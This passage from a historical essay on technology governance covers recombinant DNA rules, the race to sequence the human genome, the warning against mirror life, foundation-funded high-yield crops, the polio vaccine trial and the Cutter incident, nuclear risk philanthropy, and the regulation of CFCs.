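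In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents, including a nurse and a nun, reviewed it. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH rules with a few additions. In 1977 the council made those rules binding on everyone in the city, including companies, which Congress would not do nationally. The law didn't drive the industry away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

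Elsewhere most companies said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily. The drug maker Eli Lilly asked the NIH for permission to grow engineered bacteria in larger quantities than the guidelines allowed, although it had no legal duty to do so. In 1980 the NIH set up a scheme in which companies could submit their plans for review and keep their trade secrets. Companies had good reasons to cooperate, because an accident would have frightened investors and open defiance might have revived the bills in Congress. But the NIH could not punish a company that quietly ignored the rules, so it is hard to know how many did.

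The rules also influenced how people made the first important product, human insulin. In 1978 a Harvard team wanted to copy the human insulin gene, but the guidelines required a maximum-security laboratory, so the researchers flew to a British government laboratory for biological defence. Their experiment failed because their material had become contaminated. The Californian company Genentech and its partners at a hospital research centre instead built the gene chemically, so the strictest rules did not apply, and they succeeded that summer. The guidelines may have helped Genentech win, though they did not cause Harvard's contamination.

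The NIH began to loosen the guidelines at the end of 1978 and within a few years had exempted most routine experiments, mainly because of new evidence. Researchers had tested whether weakened laboratory bacteria could survive in people and whether engineered bacteria could spread disease, and the results were reassuring. Nobody had fallen ill from the work. Scientists also complained that colleagues abroad and in companies were getting ahead of them. Much of the evidence came from researchers who would benefit from looser rules, which is a reason for caution, but decades of later experience have mostly supported their conclusions.

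### What the meeting left out

Critics of Asilomar point out that the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda and hardly involved the public. Campos notes that technical questions dominated and that nobody discussed who would be affected by the technology. Berg later defended the narrow agenda. The organisers had three and a half days to decide whether experiments could safely continue, and they thought a wider discussion would get in the way.

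The defence is reasonable for a meeting that had to reach a decision, but it doesn't explain why nobody dealt with the other subjects soon afterwards. Governments had already negotiated a treaty banning biological weapons, which came into force a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union had signed it but secretly ran a huge weapons programme, which included work on genetically engineered germs. Rules about laboratory accidents could not stop a government that wanted to cause harm. The Cambridge panel shows that members of the public without scientific training could study the question for a few months and reach a sensible answer.

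A more recent criticism is that the meeting treated safety as a matter of keeping organisms inside the laboratory. *The Spirit of Asilomar*, a meeting held fifty years later, devoted a theme to organisms that people intend to release, such as engineered crops. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by one of that theme's leaders, argues that the old approach doesn't fit these organisms.

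### Genentech and the patent on a living thing

Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, founded Genentech with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson in April 1976, two months before the NIH guidelines came out. Lilly licensed the company's insulin process and began selling the insulin after the US drug regulator approved it in 1982. The regulator could refuse any new medicine, so companies were always subject to government rules. The regulator's rules mainly protected patients from the product, while the NIH guidelines dealt with what might escape during research.

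The government also made the business more attractive. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Ananda Chakrabarty, a scientist at General Electric, could patent a bacterium he had altered to break down crude oil. Opponents had warned about the hazards of genetic research, but the majority said these were a matter for Congress. In October Genentech sold shares to the public for the first time. The price rose from $35 to $88 within an hour, although the company had no product on the market. In December Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which let universities own inventions they had made with federal money.

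Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in 1974. The NIH, which had paid for some of the research, agreed in 1978 that the universities could keep the rights if companies that licensed the method followed NIH safety guidelines. This condition could reach companies that took no grants, but it came too late to matter much. The patent office didn't grant the first patent until December 1980, when the NIH had already relaxed many of the rules.

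Leung dates the commercial phase of biotechnology from 1980 to 2000. During those years, research spending by the US drug industry overtook public spending. In 1980 the members of the industry's trade association spent about $2 billion on research, compared with an NIH budget of about $3.4 billion. By 1990 they were spending about $8.4 billion and the NIH about $7.6 billion. These figures cover all kinds of medical research, so they are only a rough guide to spending on genetic engineering.

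### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project was a later attempt by governments to keep the lead. The NIH and the US Department of Energy started it in 1990, aiming to sequence all human DNA by 2005 for about $3 billion. They set aside 3 to 5% of their genome budgets to study the project's ethical, legal and social effects, which few research programmes had done before. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for much of the British work. At a meeting it sponsored in Bermuda in 1996, the main laboratories agreed to put new sequence data online within a day, free for anyone to use.

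In May 1998 Craig Venter, a biologist who had once worked at the NIH, announced that a new company would sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million. The company, later named Celera, planned to sell access to its data. Its parent company also made the fastest sequencing machines and sold them to both Celera and the public Human Genome Project.

Some members of Congress asked why taxpayers should keep paying for the public genome project. Within days the Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its funding so that its laboratory near Cambridge, England, could sequence a third of the genome. This probably made it harder for the US to abandon the project, because its partners would continue anyway. The Trust, a charity, had helped to keep the sequence free when the American government might have left the job to a company.

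Competition from Celera sped up the public project. In October 1998 the project's leaders moved the finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001. Five months later they moved the draft to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public laboratories finished in April 2003, apart from stretches that nobody could yet read. Some of the speed-up would have happened without Celera, because anyone could buy the new machines. But the public leaders changed their dates soon after a rival appeared, probably not by coincidence.

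Celera had less effect on the technology's direction. It used the free public data alongside its own, but its customers could not share Celera's data. Its database became less valuable as the public laboratories caught up, and in 2005 the company gave its sequence to a public archive.

The economist Heidi Williams used the overlap between the two projects to measure how Celera's restrictions affected later work. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), she studied about 1,700 genes that Celera had sequenced before the public project did. Researchers could look at Celera's data, but companies had to negotiate a licence to use it commercially. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, within about two years. Williams counted the scientific papers and genetic tests related to these genes and compared them with those for genes that had always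 been public. She also followed individual genes over time, in case Celera's were less interesting to begin with. She estimates that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

The world may still have been better off with Celera, because the loss affected fewer than a tenth of human genes, while an earlier finish helped people working on all of them. Property rights don't necessarily hold back research, either. In later work with Bhaven Sampat, Williams found that patents on human genes had no measurable effect on follow-on research. Celera's terms for access to its data seem to have mattered more than ownership itself. Those terms could have lasted much longer than two years if no public project had caught up with Celera.

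### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024 Venter and 37 other scientists called for mirror organisms never to be created. Life on Earth builds its DNA and proteins from molecules with one "handedness", like a left or right glove. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Science*) warned that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of species. They thought such bacteria were at least a decade away, and argued that nobody should try to make them or fund the work. They did not ask for new limits on mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce, which may be useful as medicines.

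Others had warned about this extreme risk before. Smith (2025), who leads a non-profit on the subject, pointed to a 1992 letter in *Science* and a 2010 magazine article in his *Opening remarks* to a workshop. Hardly anyone followed these up, because mirror organisms seemed so far off. In February 2019, about 30 scientists and ethicists met to suggest exciting projects for the National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria. John Glass, who was there, told Ornes that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists attended. The foundation then awarded a $3 million grant for work on mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Chinese and German government funders also supported mirror biology.

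Open Philanthropy, a private funder now called Coefficient Giving, took the danger more seriously. It follows effective altruism, the idea that donors should give where their money does the most good, and had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt at MIT, who looked into mirror life and became worried. In 2022 he took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked other experts, who couldn't reassure him either. A larger group then spent months trying to disprove his concerns before publishing the article and a 299-page report.

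Kate Adamala, the article's first author, had shared the 2019 grant, and several co-authors had also hoped to make mirror life. They were arguing against their own research plans, which makes the warning more credible. The funding is a reason for some caution. Coefficient Giving also supports Smith's organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which sponsored the US National Academies' 2025 workshop on mirror biology. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* records the foundation's grant to the fund for discussions led by scientists. However, the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that neither the institute nor its staff received any money for the research.

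Some scientists think the danger is overstated. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and probably wouldn't survive well. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that a broad ban could delay useful medicines. Nobody can settle by experiment how dangerous mirror bacteria would be without making them. The stronger disagreement is about how early to stop, since some of the research that could lead to mirror life has other uses.

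### What funders and governments have done

Ornes reports that the Sloan Foundation and other large charities have said they will not pay for work leading to a mirror microbe. Ireland (2026) found in *Danger in the mirror* that the main British research funder had done less, only adding the subject to its guidance on misuse. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Scientists met in Singapore on 28 and 29 September to work on recommendations, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written by two of the hosts for The Straits Times. They say no binding global ban exists.

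In July 2026, a footnote in the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) added the creation of mirror organisms to the research that federal agencies may not fund. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The article also quotes specialists who think the policy's wider limits on research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

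So far the scientists' request seems to have worked. BBC Science Focus reported in 2025 that no group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism. The Mint opinion article *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* gives five reasons: the scientists agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, few scientists were involved, the pioneers were willing to give up their own work, no company had invested in it, and no country had made its standing depend on being first. These reasons are plausible, but the pause has been easy to keep because nobody has yet been able to make a mirror organism.

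The last two conditions could change. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study summarised by Homeland Security News Wire, concludes that the US must work with China in particular, because a ban among allies might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. Private money is as much of a problem as it was in 1976. The new American policy requires universities that take federal money for life sciences to report dangerous work that others fund. It only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar rules, though those that don't may lose future grants and contracts. The government acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop everyone.

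## What foundations achieved: high-yield crops, the polio vaccine and nuclear risk

Private money paid for some of the research that led to the warning about mirror life, and the Wellcome Trust helped keep the human genome sequence free. But non-profits fund only about 2% of American research, so a foundation that wants to influence a major technology usually has to do so with a small share of the total funding. People who think this can work often cite high-yield crops and the first polio vaccine. Foundations have also tried to reduce the risk of nuclear war, where success is much harder to recognise.

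### Wheat in Mexico

The Rockefeller Foundation, a New York charity built on an oil fortune, needed somewhere new to work in the early 1940s because the war had interrupted its projects in Europe and Asia. Mexico's new president wanted to modernise farming, and the US government wanted a wartime ally. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Mexican Agriculture Program, 1943-1965*, the foundation sent three professors on a 5,000-mile tour of Mexico in 1941. In 1943 it signed an agreement with the Mexican government, which set up an office for the programme and gave it land for experiments.

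Few others were doing this work. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) notes that few developing countries had large programmes for improving crops before 1950. Colonial governments had mostly studied crops they could sell abroad, such as sugar.

Norman Borlaug, who led the wheat research, began with varieties that resisted stem rust, a fungus that could ruin whole fields. He moved seed between two regions with different growing seasons, which halved the time needed to breed a variety and favoured plants that could grow in different conditions. In the 1950s he crossed his wheat with a short Japanese type he had received through the US. Heavily fertilised tall wheat tends to fall over because its heads become too heavy for the stalks. Short wheat stays upright and puts more of its energy into grain.

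Mexico was growing enough wheat for itself by 1956, before its farmers had the short varieties. The Mexican government deserves some of the credit, because it had built irrigation in the main wheat region. Training may have mattered as much as the seeds. More than 550 Mexican graduates worked in the programme in its first twenty years, and the foundation paid for over half of them to take higher degrees in the US.

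### Rice, India and Pakistan

In 1960 the Ford and Rockefeller foundations started the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, with the "help and approval" of the Philippine government (Chandler, 1992, *An Adventure in Applied Science*). Ford was richer and paid for the buildings, while Rockefeller had more experience and took charge of the staff and the research, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. *International Rice Research Institute*, an entry on the campaigner-run wiki SourceWatch, puts their joint pledge at $7 million. The institute's breeders were soon making over 2,500 crosses between varieties a year, compared with a few dozen in India's whole national programme. In 1966 they released IR8, a short rice that newspapers called a miracle.

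The foundations had political as well as charitable motives. Candelaria (2024) argues that rivalry between the US and the Soviet Union helped to establish the institute, and Gollin and colleagues think fear of peasant revolutions was one reason for American support. The foundations were legally independent of the US government, but in this case they wanted much the same thing.

In 1963 the Indian and Pakistani governments invited Borlaug to assess their wheat. He sent Mexican seeds to New Delhi, where they yielded over 55 bushels an acre in their first year, while Indian wheat had been stuck at 11 or 12. When he returned in 1965, most of the plots looked poor because scientists had not followed his advice on fertiliser and weeds, but two men he had trained in Mexico had good crops. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Agriculture Program in India, 1950s-1960s* credits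 his critical report with changing the government's mind.

India then ordered 18,000 tons of Mexican seed for more than $2.5 million, the largest seed purchase anyone had made. It also passed a seed law and guaranteed farmers a price for their grain. Pakistan and Turkey placed even larger orders the next year. By 1970 farmers in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat. The foundations had paid for the breeding and trained some of the scientists, but only governments could buy seed and guarantee grain prices on this scale.

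The foundations also handed over the research itself. By the late 1960s they were supporting four international centres and could not afford to support them indefinitely. They met other donors several times at a Rockefeller conference centre in Bellagio, Italy, and in 1971 these meetings led to the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research (CGIAR). STEPS Centre's *Bellagio Conference on international agricultural research* describes CGIAR as a network led by the World Bank. It grew to 16 centres and 39 donors, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *The Consultative Group on International Agriculture Research (CGIAR) is established*.

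In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gary Toenniessen on Leveraging Research to Transform Global Food Systems*, a former staff member recalls that the World Bank agreed to give CGIAR $50 million a year. This was probably after 1972, because all donors together gave only about $20 million that year. CGIAR now spends nearly $1 billion a year.

### What the crops were worth

Gollin and colleagues tried to measure how much the new varieties added to incomes in the developing world. This is difficult because countries that adopted them early may have been better governed, or growing faster anyway.

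The international centres released new wheat in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, barley in 1979 and cassava in 1984. Gollin and colleagues compared each crop's yield before and after its release with the yields of other crops in the same country, including nine minor ones that nobody had made much effort to improve. Good weather or more tractors should help all of a country's crops, so a gain in only one, starting when the new seeds appeared, was probably due to the seeds. Yields had followed similar trends before the releases. Ten years afterwards, yields of the improved crops were 9% ahead, and after forty years, 75% ahead.

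Gollin and colleagues then used what each country had grown in the early 1960s to predict how much it would gain. Suppose half of a country's food output came from crops whose yields the new varieties raised by 80%, and the other half from crops with no new varieties. Its predicted gain would be 40%. A country that happened to grow more cassava would have a smaller predicted gain, regardless of how well it was governed. Finally, they checked whether countries with larger predicted gains had become richer.

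Gollin and colleagues estimate that high-yield crop varieties raised yields by 44% in the average country by 2010, and that delaying them by ten years would have reduced income per person in 2010 by 17%. The total loss would have been about $83 trillion, roughly one year of world output. The delay would also have added 223 million people to the developing world, because better harvests reduced births more than they reduced deaths.

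However, the ten years are an assumption. Gollin and colleagues say that a delay of at least a decade is "probably not unreasonable", but their method doesn't test how much later high-yield crops would have arrived without the centres. For rice, the delay might have been short. A government station in Taiwan had already bred a short, high-yielding variety, and Chinese breeders had produced another in 1959. India tried the Taiwanese rice before it had IR8, although an Indian official had brought the seeds from the foundations' institute.

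The $83 trillion also covers the period after 1971, when governments paid for most of the research, so it doesn't measure what the two foundations achieved. Gollin wrote early drafts while on a CGIAR panel that assesses the value of CGIAR's research, which may have biased the estimate. Even if the true benefit was a hundredth of the estimate, it would still be far more than anyone spent on the breeding.

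### Damage and unequal gains

The new varieties needed a lot of fertiliser and water, and farmers often used more pesticide with them. In the Indian state of Punjab, people have had to dig deeper wells as the water table has fallen. Borlaug replied that higher yields save forests, because farmers can grow the same amount of food on less land. Gollin and colleagues found some support for this, as countries that gained more from the new crops used less land for food than they otherwise would have. But they left environmental damage out of their calculation of benefits, so they can't say how much that damage would reduce the total benefit.

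Critics also argued that the programme favoured farmers who already had irrigation and could borrow money for fertiliser. This was true at first in many places. Smaller farmers often adopted the seeds a few years later, and poor people in towns gained from cheaper food. Gollin and colleagues also found that infant mortality fell more where the predicted gains were larger. The differences between regions lasted longer because many African countries relied on cassava, millet and sorghum, for which good new varieties came late or raised yields only a little.

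Another hazard was that farmers who bought the new seeds would stop growing traditional varieties, which breeders might later need to develop resistance to a new disease. *From working collections to the World Germplasm Project* traces how the Rockefeller Foundation, which had collected traditional varieties for its own breeding since the 1940s, became a leader in preserving them. The concern arose only after the new crops had started to succeed. The foundation was therefore working on a danger that its own programme had helped create, and it sold no product that this work could harm.

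### How a charity chose a polio vaccine

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis raised its money from the public and had no large fortune behind it. *Polio Politics* (2024) describes how Basil O'Connor, President Franklin Roosevelt's former law partner, worked with public relations firms on a series of dances for the president's birthday in 1934. The dances raised money for a retreat that Roosevelt, who had caught polio as an adult, had set up for other patients. They led to the National Foundation, which started work in 1938. That year a radio appeal for dimes, or ten-cent coins, brought more than two and a half million of them to the White House. People kept giving because they were frightened of polio, which mostly paralysed children.

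The foundation spent most of the money on patients' care, but it also became the main funder of American polio research. It supported John Enders and his colleagues, who learned in 1949 to grow the virus in ordinary tissue, which eventually allowed companies to produce it in bulk. It also funded the two main rivals to develop a vaccine. Jonas Salk, at the University of Pittsburgh, killed the virus with formaldehyde. Albert Sabin, at the University of Cincinnati, wanted to use a weakened live virus, which he expected to give longer protection. *Vaccines Through Centuries* lists speed, simplicity and safety as the advantages of Salk's approach, since a killed virus cannot become dangerous again.

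Many virus experts preferred to wait for a live vaccine. O'Connor did not want to wait, and in 1953 he set up a small committee, without the researchers working on rival vaccines, to plan a trial of Salk's killed vaccine. As a result, the US used a killed vaccine first, years before Sabin's live vaccine was ready.

### The 1954 trial

At first the foundation planned to vaccinate second-graders, aged seven and eight, and compare them with children in the grades above and below. This "observed control" design needed no dummy injections. According to Crawford (2019), Salk opposed a randomised trial with placebos. But well-off families were more likely to volunteer, and their children were more likely to get polio, probably because children in cleaner homes caught the virus later, when it did more harm. Comparing volunteers with everyone else would therefore have made the vaccine look worse than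 it was.

Some state health officials wanted placebos, and so did Thomas Francis, the University of Michigan scientist the foundation asked to judge the results. The trial used both designs. Meldrum's *A calculated risk* reports that 84 areas in 11 states gave children either vaccine or placebo at random, without telling anyone which. The other areas kept the original plan, without placebos. Altogether, 623,972 children had injections and more than a million others served as uninjected controls. The direct costs were over $5 million, according to Meier's *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever*.

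These are the results from the areas that used placebos:

| Group | Children | Paralytic polio | Deaths from polio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 200,745 | 33 | 0 |
| Placebo | 201,229 | 115 | 4 |

About 16 in every 100,000 vaccinated children got paralytic polio, compared with 57 in the placebo group, a reduction of 71%. Meldrum gives the official estimate of 80 to 90%, which was higher, probably because laboratory tests had ruled out some children whose paralysis had other causes.

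The randomised part of the trial also made the result hard to dispute. *More on polio and randomized clinical trials* argues that the trial had to convince jealous rivals as well as neutral scientists. Francis had once taught Salk, so he wasn't a complete outsider, but he insisted on running the evaluation without interference. His report, *Evaluation of the 1954 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial*, calls the work "a public and scientific trust".

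O'Connor had committed $9 million to buy polio vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked, so that companies would keep producing it. Governments did the same for the mRNA vaccines in 2020, on a much larger scale.

### The Cutter incident

On 12 April 1955 Francis announced the results, and the federal government licensed the vaccine the same day. Within two weeks some vaccinated children were paralysed. Most had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a family company in California.

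Companies had to leave the virus in formaldehyde long enough to kill it, but not so long that it no longer produced immunity. Salk had calculated the time needed from how fast the virus died. At Cutter, bits of cell debris probably protected some of the virus, so it survived longer than he had predicted. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* confirms that some batches still contained live virus. Cutter had tested them, but a test on a small sample can easily miss a few live particles in a large tank.

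Around 120,000 children received vaccine containing live virus. By the usual count, 40,000 of them developed mild polio. The vaccine severely paralysed 164 people and killed ten, including relatives and neighbours who caught the virus from vaccinated children.

For the 1954 trial, the National Foundation had required each company to make 11 batches in a row without live virus, and the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the NIH all tested the vaccine. When the government licensed the vaccine, it dropped the rule about consecutive batches and relied mainly on the companies' own records. Cutter had thrown away about a third of its batches because it found live virus in them, but it did not have to tell the regulator. Bernice Eddy, an NIH scientist, had found live virus in Cutter's vaccine in 1954, but her superiors did not act on her finding.

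The charity had therefore been stricter as a buyer than the government had been as the regulator. It shares some of the blame for the hurry, though, because its advance order meant that millions of doses had been made before the vaccine was licensed.

Once children fell ill, federal officials quickly asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine, on 27 April, and set up a national system for tracking polio cases. They soon suspended all polio vaccination while they inspected the factories. Companies then had to filter the virus more carefully, use more sensitive tests and report every batch, including those that failed. The NIH's small vaccine laboratory became a separate division with many more staff. In 1958 a jury decided that Cutter had not been negligent but should still pay the families, because it had sold a vaccine that caused the disease it was supposed to prevent.

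### Pugwash

Foundations that work on nuclear war have no measure of results comparable to the count of sick children at the end of a vaccine trial, and no company could sell them a solution.

In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scholars called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later 22 people, including Leo Szilard and three Soviet scientists, met in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist born nearby, paid for the meeting. The Pugwash conferences have continued since.

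Scientists at these meetings could suggest ideas that diplomats could not raise without appearing to make an offer. In the 1960s some of the Americans argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get past them. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when President Lyndon Johnson made it in 1967. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited such defences.

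In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives scientists from both countries much of the credit for changing Soviet policy. They probably did help, since some of the Soviet participants advised their government. But missile defences were also expensive and didn't work well, which gave both governments a reason to limit them even without the scientists' advice.

### Carnegie money and the Nunn-Lugar programme

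The clearest case of a foundation helping to reduce an extreme risk comes from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and had nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Someone might have stolen or sold some of them, or a new country might have kept them. Since the early 1980s, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation despite its name, had been funding research on how to avoid nuclear war. One of the groups it supported, led by the physicist Ashton Carter at Harvard, studied what could happen to these weapons.

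Senator Sam Nunn was already worried, but early that November he and Representative Les Aspin had to drop a plan for $1 billion of aid to the Soviet Union because other members of Congress did not want to send money there during a recession at home. On 19 November Carter explained his group's findings to Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, also attended. Two days later Carter repeated them to a larger group of senators over breakfast. Before the end of the month the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million to secure and destroy Soviet weapons.

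By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up the nuclear weapons they had inherited. Over two decades, the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads.

Nunn would probably have tried again without the Harvard study, so Carnegie deserves only part of the credit. But a similar plan had failed only weeks earlier, and the study gave the senators a detailed account of the danger and what to do about it. Carnegie's grants had also given experts time to work on the subject before it became urgent. Carter and William Perry, another expert at the first meeting, later oversaw the programme at the Defense Department.

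### MacArthur withdraws

This kind of funding can disappear quickly. The MacArthur Foundation, a large charity in Chicago, had supported work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s. In some years in the second half of the 2010s, it supplied around half of all foundation money for the subject. Much of its later work aimed to reduce the world's stocks of material usable in nuclear bombs. Consultants who reviewed this work saw no clear route to that goal. In 2021, the year before Russia invaded Ukraine, the foundation announced that it would leave the field after a last round of grants.

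MacArthur acted reasonably by its own standards. It had set a goal, hired people to check its progress and moved its money when their findings were discouraging. But even a successful attempt to prevent nuclear war would leave little to measure, so a funder that expects visible progress will tend to stop funding work on extreme risks. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes a similar lack of feedback in charitable work on extreme risks from AI.

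Few other funders could replace the money. Companies that make weapons had no reason to pay for research on reducing them, and experts who take government money may find it harder to criticise government policy. A foundation can take up a neglected danger because it doesn't have to please voters or customers, but this also means nobody can make it keep funding the work.

### When a small amount of money was enough

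In the successful cases, foundations took on a problem others had neglected, began with a fairly cheap step, and found a government or company that was ready to continue the work. The rice institute cost a few million dollars to set up, and Asian governments then had strong reasons to distribute its seeds. The vaccine trial cost a little over $5 million, and drug companies were already producing vaccine when it ended. Carnegie paid for a study, and Congress provided up to $400 million.

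The disappointing cases suggest that each condition matters. In 1967 Ford and Rockefeller opened a research institute in Nigeria for the crops and farming methods of the African tropics. The problem was badly neglected, and Ford put in more than $14 million. But the institute had to work on many crops and redesign whole farming systems, so no single new seed could have the effect that IR8 had in Asia. A review ten years later found some successes, such as better cassava, but slow results overall. In MacArthur's work on bomb material, the problem was that the governments that owned the material were not willing to take the next step.

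These are only a few cases, and the famous ones are a biased sample. People write histories of the grants that led to a vaccine or a Nobel prize, while a grant that achieved nothing may be recorded only in an annual report. Someone who looked only at the successes would overestimate how often foundations change a technology.

Polio research also had failures. *Pearl Kendrick, Grace Eldering, and the Pertussis Vaccine* mentions two failed polio vaccine trials in the 1930s, and one of the vaccines seems to have given some children the disease. In the early 1950s the National Foundation paid for trials of gamma globulin, a part of the blood that contains antibodies. According to *The clinical trials on gamma globulin for polio* (Mawdsley, 2017), researchers enrolled more than 55,000 children, struggled to keep control of the experiment and then hid the extent of the problems. The results suggested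 that gamma globulin gave a few weeks of protection, so in 1953 doctors across the US gave it to large numbers of children. A national committee examined the campaign and found no measurable benefit.

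## Chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

University and government scientists discovered the danger to the ozone layer. The companies that had caused it then developed and sold the remedy, though only once governments were about to restrict the original product. In contrast, no company could make money by reducing the risk of nuclear war, which is partly why foundations paid for that work.

A General Motors laboratory developed a group of chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in the 1920s. Early refrigerators used gases that were poisonous or flammable, and CFCs were neither. Companies later used them in air conditioners and spray cans, to make insulating foam and to clean electronic parts. In the mid-1970s DuPont had over half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

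CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe in a kitchen but also lets them last for decades in the air. They eventually drift up to the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen. The chlorine then loses that atom in a second reaction and can start again, so one chlorine atom can destroy up to 100,000 ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

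### The warning and the first ban

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air and found that nearly all the CFCs companies had ever released were still there, which he thought was harmless. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered what would eventually happen to the gases, and in 1974 they published their theory that CFCs destroy ozone in *Nature*. The Atomic Energy Commission funded Rowland's research, so the government had paid for the discovery without planning it.

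DuPont had begun paying for basic research on ozone in 1972, according to *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998). After the paper came out, DuPont and other companies gave $3–5 million for university research to test the theory, and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. According to *Du Pont*, a hostile account by the campaign group Greenpeace, a July 1975 trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish".

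Lawsuits put little pressure on the producers. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns (the judgment-proof problem), which already limits how much it has to fear from the courts. These producers had even less to fear, because nobody could trace a particular skin cancer to a particular company's gas.

Companies that used CFCs reacted faster than the government. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and in 1978 the federal government banned most of them. This was a fairly easy first step, because spray makers could switch cheaply to other propellants or to pumps. The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners or foam, which had no such cheap alternative.

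The ban still hurt the American producers. They had more factories than they needed, and after inflation their prices did not rise for over a decade. European governments had mostly rejected a ban, so European companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. DuPont had learned that a rule in one country could help its foreign rivals.

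In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. The group needed to do little, because reports from the National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 lowered the expected loss of ozone from well over 10% to 2–4%, and the new Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation.

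### The ozone hole and the treaty

In May 1985 three scientists at the government-funded British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Models had predicted a small loss over many decades. NASA's satellites had also recorded the low readings, but its computers had marked them as possible errors.

Nobody yet knew whether CFCs had caused the "hole" over Antarctica, but it frightened people more than any forecast of gradual loss had. EPA officials soon said that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up. In mid-1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, looked at the company's production forecasts. Growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the loss of aerosols. The scientists found that this growth would cause significant ozone loss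 in almost every scenario they tested. DuPont's managers accepted their advice, and that September the company announced its support for an international limit.

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their production of CFCs by the end of the century. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a producer could gain little by moving to one of them. The EPA had wanted a complete phase-out within about ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. The company accepted the treaty partly because it was milder than the American law it expected without one, and partly because it bound the Europeans too.

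The evidence became much stronger within months. Research aircraft over Antarctica found that the air in the ozone hole contained chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine destroys ozone. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Later that month an international panel that included McFarland reported that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere, by up to 6% in winter. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

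In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries make the change. The US later brought its own deadline forward to the end of 1995.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

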